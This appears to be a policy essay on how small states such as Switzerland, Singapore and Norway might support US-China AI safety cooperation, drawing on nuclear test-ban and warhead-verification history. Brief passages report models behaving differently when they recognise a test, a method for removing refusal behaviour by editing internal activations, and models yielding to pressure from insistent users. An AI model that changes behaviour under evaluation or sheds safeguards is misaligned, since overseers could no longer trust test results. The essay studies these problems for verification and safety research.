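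The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report on AI agents gives ten principles for managing their risks, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) and "interruptibility" (people can stop an agent while it is working). The conference also got some frontier developers to share information about their own practices, not just opinions about research.

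Some of the priorities directly concern the risk of losing control of AI. The contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and clear "red lines" for abilities that would let a model undermine human control. They also want ways to check the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI. Experts from rival countries can evidently discuss the most serious risks as well as uncontroversial ones.

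#### Whether it changed anyone's research

According to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the conference organisers wanted the list to encourage international research and inform discussions between scientists and policymakers. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site, recommends it to governments and developers as a shared research roadmap. These are hopes for how people will use the list. Better evidence of its influence would be a funder moving money to a neglected topic, or a developer starting a project it had previously turned down, because of the list.

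Even then, it would be hard to tell how much the Consensus mattered. The 2025 draft drew on priorities from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute. If Anthropic now works on a topic from the list, it may be following its own earlier plan. An effect would therefore be easiest to see among funders and developers that had no such plan, including the Chinese companies that joined in 2026.

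The 2026 contributors point out that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. They call for stronger incentives and accountability, which a research list cannot provide. Singapore's idea of a UN convention on AI would go further, but governments would have to sign it.

### Geneva and the power to choose the subject

Switzerland will host the next of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, it will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress, and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme and recruit senior participants. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and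 campaigners can discuss possible outcomes at a series of events called "Road to Geneva".

The event is fairly cheap, with an expected cost of nearly six million Swiss francs, and sponsors are to have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, expects it to succeed despite the rather small budget (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026). But a member of the Swiss parliament warns that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, 2026).

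Hosts do influence what these summits discuss. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* associates Bletchley Park with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with the economy and society, and New Delhi with development and inclusion. It recommends that Switzerland focus on applying existing rules, such as those on trade and human rights, instead of writing new ones. The article promotes the work of Diplo, a foundation that offers training and events around the summit, so it is not impartial about what Geneva can achieve. A summit devoted to existing rules would also offer little to anyone who thinks those rules don't cover loss of control over a frontier model.

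Switzerland's two priorities are broad enough for almost any government to accept. This may attract more delegations, but it leaves the difficult choices to be made during the preparations. If the Swiss want to do something specific for frontier safety, they could, for example, ask developers and governments to agree before June on a draft list of incidents to report. Without a draft, leaders will have two days to write one after they arrive.

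The earlier summits also cast doubt on the value of neutrality. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, although the host, Britain, is a close American ally. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, co-hosted by South Korea, another American ally, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined American companies in making safety commitments. These promises were general. A neutral host might matter more for promises that require rival powers to give something up, but the summits have not produced any that would test this.

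#### A seat for an institution

Geneva's stronger claim is that international organisations already work there. It is the UN's main European base, and even small countries tend to have diplomats there. In July 2026 it hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that attracted several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Most of those countries would not be heard at a summit limited to the leading AI powers.

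At the Dialogue, though, Rösti also spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He called for AI to be firmly anchored in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance. China doesn't belong to the coalition and may have heard this as criticism. A government can promote its values and still host talks between rivals, but hosting becomes harder if it promotes them too loudly.

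A permanent institution needs more trust than a meeting, because its staff may keep confidential records for decades. Rivals are also reluctant to join an institution that one of them controls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. At about the same time, the idea of an American-led coalition to shape AI rules came up at the G7. If China and the United States wanted to belong to the same AI body, they would find it easier to agree on Geneva or Singapore as its host than on Shanghai or Washington. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests, for instance, is based in neutral Austria.

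Switzerland can offer to host such a body, but it can't make rival powers want one, and there is little sign that Washington does. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he rejected global regulation again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### What the United States and China agreed without a host

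The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in a neutral city, Geneva, in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue.

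Analysts blame the delegations, though they disagree about what was wrong with them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes both teams as generalists without the technical skill or the authority to deal with frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while the Americans saw them as a matter of security and technology governance. None of these problems has much to do with the location, since the Swiss could not choose either delegation. The talks lapsed when the US administration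 changed.

The next round began when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

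Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

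| Meeting | Host | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Switzerland, neutral | US and Chinese officials | An exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Peru, as APEC host | Biden and Xi | Humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Singapore, April 2025 | Singapore, on good terms with both | Researchers and company staff | A list of research priorities |
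| Washington, September 2026 | United States | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China | Trump and Xi | Humans to be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

Governments agreed to the most when their leaders met, regardless of who hosted. Lima is the only case in which a third country hosted an agreement on AI between the United States and China, and Biden and Xi were already there for APEC. These cases don't support the idea that rivals concede more in a neutral city, but they don't prove that the choice of host is irrelevant either, because the sample is small and leaders tend to announce what their officials have already settled.

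Trade talks between the same governments support the same conclusion, since China made the larger of two deals without neutral ground. In Geneva in May 2025, the two governments agreed to reduce tariffs and issued what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) calls their first joint statement on trade in many years. Later that year they reached a broader deal in South Korea, an American ally that hosts US troops. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths, retaliation against American chip companies and access to China's market. Both accounts come from a government advertising its own success, and the leaders met only in South Korea, which may help explain why that deal was broader.

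#### What the direct talks left open

The 2026 agreements contain little detail. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose. Udinmwen (2026) notes the same problem with the Shenzhen understanding in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If a person approves a list of targets that an AI has drawn up in seconds, the two governments might disagree about whether a human was involved. The competition also continued, with the US Commerce Department tightening its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

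The United States and China did not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a Chinese text that still refers to "AI". This difference is harmless, but a similar difference in how they define an incident would not be. Suppose that a Chinese model escaped from a test environment and an American company noticed. If the American definition covered escapes and the Chinese one covered only attacks, Washington would expect a warning that Beijing saw no reason to send. A host that prepares a single draft could catch such gaps before the leaders meet.

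Experts in Singapore have already done related work. The 2026 Consensus lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority, and its contributors include people who know how developers find and record such incidents. But the contributors lack authority. The Asia Society paper describes an "expertise-authority gap" within both governments, where the officials who understand frontier models can't make decisions about them and those who can decide don't understand the models well enough. The Singapore conference has the same weakness, since its 2026 contributors include a research academy under China's industry ministry but no US federal agency.

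A small state could therefore help most by hosting technical meetings that support the direct talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between experts in which neither side trades concessions. Those experts could meet in Singapore between summits and refer anything political to their capitals. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing where Xiao is deputy director, argues that unofficial talks between scholars and retired officers keep communication going and can eventually support official ones. Such talks would have been especially useful between 2024 and 2026, and would be again if the current dialogue collapsed.

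It is hard to tell whether ideas from such meetings reach the leaders. Roytburg observes that when Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control, he nearly repeated what Yoshua Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council the day before. Bengio also helped lead both Singapore conferences. But China had used almost the same words in its 2023 governance proposal, so Xi's wording could have come from there.

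### What neutrality requires

A country can act as a neutral go-between only if the rivals believe it is neutral, whatever it declares about itself. In 2022 Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, but Moscow refused on the grounds that the Swiss had adopted the EU's sanctions and were no longer neutral. The Swiss government disagreed, but that did not make Switzerland any more useful as a go-between.

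Secret ties can do more harm than open ones. For decades a Swiss company called Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company and had its machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in 2020.

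Algeria carried messages between Iran and the United States while Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979 to 1981. A former head of the US National Security Agency told The Washington Post that both Iran and Algeria had used Crypto AG's machines, which helped the agency answer most of President Carter's questions about Iranian thinking. Algeria may have behaved entirely properly as a mediator, but the United States could still read its messages.

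A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG. A government that wants to hold confidential AI data for both powers would therefore have to convince them that it controls its companies and spies as well as its diplomats. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. Most of the countries that trusted the Swiss label were less able to check it.

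The scandal did not stop the United States and China from meeting in Geneva in 2024 and 2025. Delegations bring their own equipment and assume that others are listening, so they need little from the host except a room and reasonable security. An institution that stored reports about unreleased models would need much more from its host. Switzerland's reputation may be good enough to host a summit but not to host such an institution.

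### Profiting from ambiguity

The case for Singapore is that it is useful to both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls Singapore, South Korea and India "technological swing states", meaning countries with enough technical ability to matter and enough freedom to avoid choosing permanently between the United States and China. Tran argues that they gain influence because frontier AI is opaque. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and neither power can reliably check the other's claims, so both must rely more on audits, certificates and documented procedures, which a trusted third country can supply.

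South Korea, Singapore and India use their positions differently. South Korea delays and hedges because its chipmakers depend on American equipment and Chinese customers. It therefore obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with different powers on different tasks and making its rules compatible with several systems. India tries to change how others define the problem, for example by getting them to discuss development as well as security.

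Tran's theory helps explain why Chinese and American companies both send people to Singapore, but it doesn't show that either government has conceded anything because of Singapore. Tran says the study is not a full causal theory, and it covers only three countries. The South Korean example also shows that such a position can be fragile, since by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling it might withdraw the waivers.

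Being a swing state can also conflict with being a neutral host. A swing state benefits from keeping both powers unsure what it will do next, whereas a host has to be predictable. A swing state may also be tempted to keep the powers distrustful, since it could lose business if they no longer needed a broker. This temptation is probably weak for Singapore, which depends on trade and would lose far more from a complete break between its largest partners than it could earn as their go-between.

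Pressure from one side is a bigger danger. Tran counts the data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run in Singapore among the country's strengths, because they make it central to the region's data traffic. But they also give the US government leverage over Singapore. The chip restrictions that the US tightened in November 2026 cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A Singaporean data centre that turns away a Chinese customer to comply with them is enforcing one rival's rules against the other, even if Singapore's government says it is neutral.

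## Can outsiders verify an agreement between the powers?

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Verification means checking compliance by methods that don't rely on trust. Countries without nuclear weapons helped develop such methods for nuclear agreements. Sweden and Norway worked for two decades on detecting secret underground tests, and the resulting network works well. Norway later helped Britain study how to confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead, a problem that is still unsolved. Verifying limits on AI looks more like confirming that a warhead was dismantled than like detecting a test.

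### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody could reliably check a ban on them. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a 1988 study for the US Congress, estimated that 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 and 59,000 reach magnitude 3.

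Norway's rock is good for recording tremors from the former Soviet Union. In 1968 the Norwegian government agreed to let the United States pay for a large seismic array there, a group of seismometers that work together. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly. The array had 22 clusters of instruments spread over 110 kilometres. NORSAR, the institution that ran it, was named after the array. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked at NORSAR, tell its history in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

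A distant tremor reaches each cluster at a slightly different time. A computer lines up the recordings and adds them together, which strengthens the tremor's signal while the random background noise partly cancels out. With N recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of about √N, or nearly five for 22 clusters.

Seismologists then looked for several differences between explosions and earthquakes:

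- **Location.** Large parts of the Soviet Union had almost no earthquakes, so a tremor there was suspicious.
- **Depth.** Many earthquakes start more than 10 kilometres down, but the deepest nuclear explosions had been at about 2.5 kilometres.
- **Type of wave.** An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in every direction, which mainly produces compression waves that travel through the Earth. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces much stronger waves along the surface.

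The third difference was the most useful, but an explosion's surface waves are so faint that a single instrument may miss them. *Initial Discrimination Results from the Norwegian Seismic Array* (Filson and Bungum, 1972) used the new array to measure the surface waves from 34 events in central Asia, and took the strength of the compression waves from an American government list. It identified 10 explosions and 22 earthquakes, with no overlap between the two groups, but could not classify the other two events because of noise. An explosion in eastern Kazakhstan and an earthquake in central Russia both measured 5.2 by their compression waves, but the explosion measured 2.6 by its surface waves and the earthquake 5.7. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves were more than a thousand times as strong, after allowing for distance.

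The method had limits. Filson and Bungum also measured five events in western Russia that they assumed were explosions, and two of these looked much like earthquakes. A country could also muffle a test. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, a muffled nuclear explosion of 1 to 10 kilotons might look like an ordinary mining blast of 10 to 100 tons.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists had discussed these problems at disarmament meetings in Geneva since 1958. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that after one such meeting in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. For all 20 years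 of its existence, Swedes chaired the group and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its scientific secretary. Within about a year of its founding, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states had taken part.

Governments asked the group how to detect and identify tremors, but would decide for themselves whether to ban tests. Its first report, in 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Each would send short readings on every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, and supply the full recording only on request. International data centres would combine the readings to locate each tremor. The group then ran three trials of the system.

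| Trial | Stations | Data centres | What participants exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington (Virginia) | Short readings only |
| April–June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | Short readings and parts of the full recordings |
| 1995–2000 | 133 by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Arlington only | Continuous data from the main stations, and extra data from others on request |

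The first trial showed that the stations needed better equipment and common standards. In the second, the four centres each analysed the data and took turns merging their results into one list. The group concluded from this that the final system should have a single centre. The third trial was a full rehearsal. It had about 50 staff in Arlington and cost an estimated $30 million a year, most of which the United States paid.

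NORSAR could not afford to host a data centre, but it supplied the method that the Arlington centre's software used to match signals from different stations. The software lays a grid over the globe and calculates when a tremor at each grid point would reach each station. If enough stations recorded signals at the times calculated for one point, the software reports an event there.

Countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 and based its monitoring system on this work. The Norwegians also helped settle a dispute between two nuclear powers. China wanted an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, and Russia refused. According to Ringdal and colleagues, NORSAR's delegates suggested instead a seismic station on the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen, which could pick up sound waves that had crossed the ocean. Both sides accepted. Russia then complained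 that the network would monitor its Arctic test site more closely than the American one in Nevada, and the nuclear powers agreed to add a better station near Nevada.

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. The United States later gave the Arlington software to the treaty organisation in Vienna, and in 2000 the Norwegian array became the first of 337 planned facilities to be certified. The network has detected all six North Korean tests. But the treaty is not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and some, including the United States, have not. Until they do, nobody can demand an on-site inspection.

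The staff in Vienna publish data and lists of events, and leave each member state to judge whether a country has cheated. Norway relies on NORSAR for this, but a country without seismologists has to trust somebody else's interpretation.

This is probably the best historical case for specialising. When the Cold War ended and the powers wanted a treaty, negotiators already had a tested system to work from. But the experts could not make the powers want a treaty, and the United States paid for much of the work, including Norway's array. Norway also contributed without being neutral, as a NATO ally that recorded Soviet tests for the Americans.

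### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but to check that a country has dismantled a warhead, they have to get close to it. The country will not let them see how the warhead works, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others acquire such weapons. In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could verify dismantlement within these limits. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes this as the first such collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state.

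Their main tool was an "information barrier", a device that makes a secret measurement and reveals only whether the object passed. A detector records the gamma rays coming from a closed container. A small computer compares them with the pattern for the material the host says is inside, shows a green light if they match or a red light if they don't, and deletes the data. The host has to trust the device to protect its secrets, and the inspectors have to trust it not to show green every time. The two countries therefore designed it together from ordinary electronic parts. An inspector could ask the host to swap any part before a measurement, then take the original away to examine it.

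In June 2009 they tried it in a mock inspection in Norway. The countries exchanged roles, partly to avoid passing on real secrets. Norwegians played the nuclear power "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb, and Britons played inspectors from "Luvania". A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspection went as follows:

1. The inspectors searched the dismantling area for hidden radioactive material and put seals on places through which someone might remove the plutonium.
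2. The hosts brought in a closed container that they said held the bomb, and the information barrier showed green.
3. After each stage of dismantling, the hosts presented the plutonium in a different closed container, and the inspectors measured it again. They scanned all the other containers with ordinary detectors to make sure that they were empty of radioactive material.
4. The inspectors sealed the final container and followed it to a monitored store.

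The seals had glitter scattered at random in glue, so a host could not easily forge an identical one. The inspectors photographed the pattern and compared it with a later photograph.

The barrier gave the correct result all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object from start to finish. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and at times there were so few hosts that inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

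The inspectors also never established that the object was a bomb. The barrier could confirm that a container held the right material, but a dishonest country could put that material in a fake warhead and keep the real one. Specialists call this the "initialization problem", and the exercise left it unsolved.

A later exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. This time Norwegians were the inspectors, and the British hosts had been told to put security first and volunteer little. They gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not work out how to use the barrier there. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that inspectors' confidence was also easy to disrupt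 in an American-British exercise at about the same time. A good device is therefore of little use if the host won't explain enough about the place where inspectors will use it.

Engineers later adapted the barrier to identify weapons-grade plutonium and tested it on real samples in Scotland. In 2015 it was still a research tool, and its designers expected it to be difficult to use in an actual inspection.

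### What an AI agreement would have to check

An agreement could limit how many advanced chips a country has, how much computation goes into training a model, or what the finished model can do. Chips are the easiest of these to check because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

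MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would use control over chips to limit AI training. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a similar model from scratch today.

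To enforce this, the treaty would allow groups of more than 16 leading chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent) only in monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A single hidden group could therefore do little harm, but a hundred could together reach the upper threshold in about a week if their owner found a way to train one model efficiently across separate sites.

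Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors in the data centres would then check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. At first they would need continuous physical access, but tamper-resistant features on the chips might later do some of this checking. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these could make a permitted training run more dangerous.

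#### The part for third countries

Scher and colleagues give the main role to the United States and China, which would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement and could each use their own agencies to check the other. Other countries could join the council if they had significant power or some specific leverage over AI development. For Norway, the treaty would mostly create duties, such as reporting its chips and admitting inspectors. This is realistic, because neither superpower would rely on Norway's assurances for its security. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information. Small states could help prevent this by developing information barriers for AI, even if they never sat on the council.

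Small states could play a larger part in Belfield's plan. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new agency could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, in which Singapore is already active. Its members would begin by testing models, then agree on safeguards, and eventually try inspecting data centres. A country that refused to adopt certified rules could not import the best chips. An institution like the one the Call for Control proposes could start in a similar way, but the threat of losing access to chips would work only if the countries that control the supply took part.

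Belfield also describes something close to an information barrier for chips. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a chip chosen at random. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor finds out whether the chip is in use but learns nothing about the computation. This could reveal that a supposedly idle data centre was working. It would be less useful in a busy one, because the owner could say that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, and an inspector would need other evidence to check this.

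### Testing rivals' models in a neutral country

Limits on what a model can do would be harder to check than limits on training. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and asked a laboratory in Geneva to test for this. Experts from both countries would write the test together. Each developer could then bring its model's encrypted weights and run them on sealed machines. The laboratory would announce only whether the model had passed, and then wipe the machines. The 2025 Singapore Consensus listed research on secure facilities of roughly this kind.

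The laboratory would face its own version of the initialization problem, because a developer could submit a weaker model than the one it planned to release. Such a swap would be easier to detect with software than with warheads, because a computer can turn a file of weights into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Inspectors could compare the hash from Geneva with that of the model running in the developer's data centre. They would need access to the data centre, and they would have to repeat the comparison, and perhaps the test, after every update to the model.

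A pass or fail result is also harder to trust for an AI model than for plutonium, which gives off the same gamma rays whether or not someone is measuring them. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, as an agent sometimes did in Singapore's joint evaluation with South Korea. That evaluation also caught leaks by examining everything the agents had done, a record that a strict information barrier would hide. If the laboratory showed inspectors the record, they might learn how to make the weapon or how the model worked.

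The weights would be a tempting target for spies. Belfield cites RAND's five-level scale of computer security, on which no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. A laboratory with the best American and Chinese models in one building would need much better protection. A thief could copy a model without removing anything, so the owner might not notice. The Crypto AG affair would also give Beijing a reason to doubt Swiss assurances. Washington might refuse to let the weights leave the country, since in June 2026 it treated even remote use by foreigners as an export.

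A neutral laboratory therefore probably could not test the powers' best models today. Inspectors could instead take a jointly designed testing device to the developer's data centre, just as the warhead inspectors travelled to the warhead. The model weights would stay in the data centre, but the inspectors would depend on the host to explain the site, the same difficulty that arose in Britain in 2010.

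A neutral country could still host the development of such a device. American and Chinese engineers could work with an open model instead of a secret one, just as the British and Norwegian teams used cobalt instead of plutonium. One team could hide a forbidden training run in a Norwegian or Singaporean data centre while the other tried to find it, and then they could swap roles. This would need no treaty, put no secret weights at risk, and show which methods fail before anyone had to rely on them.

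### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

NORSAR could record Soviet nuclear tests without Moscow's permission because the seismic waves reached Norway. A training run sends out no such signal. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether it is training a banned model or running a permitted one. Research on a better algorithm may leave no physical trace. To monitor AI, Norway would therefore need the powers' cooperation from the beginning, and small states' testers have struggled to get even early access to models.

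Failing to detect a violation could also matter more with AI than with nuclear testing, because a single undetected training run could produce a model that its owner could copy as often as it liked. One small nuclear test that escaped detection would probably not change the balance between the superpowers.

AI methods also become outdated much faster. Earthquakes behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so the basic design from the experts' 1978 report survived into the treaty. By contrast, the newest OpenAI models beat Britain's Zero Energy range at the first attempt. A limit on training has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with the same amount of computation to become steadily more capable as algorithms and data improve. Experts on AI verification would have to keep revising the tests and limits after an agreement took effect, and the powers would have to accept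 the changes without renegotiating the whole agreement.

The experts' employers are different too. Dahlman and Israelsson worked for a Swedish government institute, and a state research council ran NORSAR. By 1970 the US government had spent about $450 million on research into detecting nuclear tests, which helped the whole field advance. Most people with direct experience of training frontier models work for the developers, whose business an agreement would restrict. They know best how someone might cheat, but a rival government would have good reason to doubt their advice. Small states could offer a few of them long-term public posts in verification, so that some of the people designing the checks would no longer work for the companies being inspected.

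## What public money and supercomputers buy for safety research

Small states would have to fund posts for verification experts from their research budgets, and they spend very little of that money on frontier safety. Norway's government has proposed NOK 30 million (roughly US$3 million) for it in 2027. That is too little to train a frontier model, but a lot of useful research only studies models that others have trained. For this work, a small state is more likely to run short of experts than of computers.

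### Research that needs few chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips running for months, but running a finished model takes far fewer. An open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) fits on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, four cost about $8,600 a month, which many university groups could afford.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, often needs no more than this. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Before a government relies on this kind of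 safeguard, it should know that anyone with the model's weights can remove it cheaply.

Designing tests also takes little computing power. *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment* describes how Simula, a Norwegian research institute, started with five models and 36 scenarios about Norwegian life, on subjects such as child welfare and the BankID login system. By August 2026 it had tested 21 models. In these tests, one AI model plays a persistent user who makes a realistic request, then rephrases it, insists and appeals to the tested model's honesty. Another model marks the conversation. Simula ran each test ten times per model.

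Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026) reports that many models answered well at first but gave in under sustained pressure. Under that pressure, even the strongest open model failed critically in about one in five responses. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently stated something false, 85–92% of responses were critical failures. The National Library of Norway had adapted some of the models to Norwegian, which raised their scores on health scenarios by up to 22.8 points. But the two largest adapted models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse than the original at resisting false claims. Simula's working theory is that the Norwegian training made them more accommodating.

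A developer in California might have missed that side effect. Simula's testing tool is free and runs locally, so a Norwegian hospital can check its own system for it. However, the scores only rank the models against each other, and Simula tested the models without the filters and other protections a hospital would normally add. The tests also reveal little about whether a model would try to escape human control.

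Theory, incident analysis and forecasting need even less computing. The main cost of a paper like *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which uses game theory to study when rivals would pause, is the researchers' time. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reports about AI failures, relies on editors and volunteers. It can only include incidents that become public, so a government that persuaded companies to report failures confidentially would gather reports that the database cannot. Epoch AI forecasts the growth of computing power partly by studying satellite images of data centres and their building permits.

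Some safety research does need a frontier developer's computers. Suppose a Finnish team invents a way to train a model so that it doesn't hide its intentions. The team can try this on a small model, but only a developer can find out whether it still works when training a far more capable one. Deceptive behaviour may also be rare or crude in small models. The Finnish result would be a good reason for a developer to try the method, but the developer would have to pay for the decisive experiment.

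Grants from Britain's AI Security Institute give a rough idea of what an ordinary project costs. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. Norway's NOK 30 million would pay for about 11 projects at £200,000 each.

### How much goes to frontier safety

Norway is unusual in giving safety its own line in the budget. *Vil bruke 120 millioner kr på KI-tiltak og ny helsechat* (Rognsvåg, 2026) lists how the government wants to spend just over NOK 120 million in new AI funding. The NOK 30 million for safety and model evaluation would go to AI Norway, a small unit in the government's digitalisation agency. Almost all the rest would help people use AI, including NOK 20 million for a public health chatbot and NOK 20 million to speed up energy licensing. Asked whether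 the total was "puny", finance minister Jens Stoltenberg replied that the measures were targeted and that the aim was not to spend as much as possible. *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that the industry group Tek Norge thought the total too small for the government's ambitions but praised the increase for AI Norway.

Even the NOK 30 million is only partly for frontier safety, because AI Norway would also advise public bodies on which models suit which purposes. Ruud (2026), who runs an AI company, doubts in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* that such a small organisation can do this well, and asks who will choose the tests and decide which errors matter most. A council official who manages the telephone queue might prefer a chatbot that answers everything, while a colleague who corrects its mistakes might prefer one that passes difficult questions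 to a person. Ruud would rather have AI Norway investigate one weakness thoroughly, so that 20 councils considering similar products don't each have to do it. That would be a good use of the money, but it would mainly help public bodies choose which products to buy.

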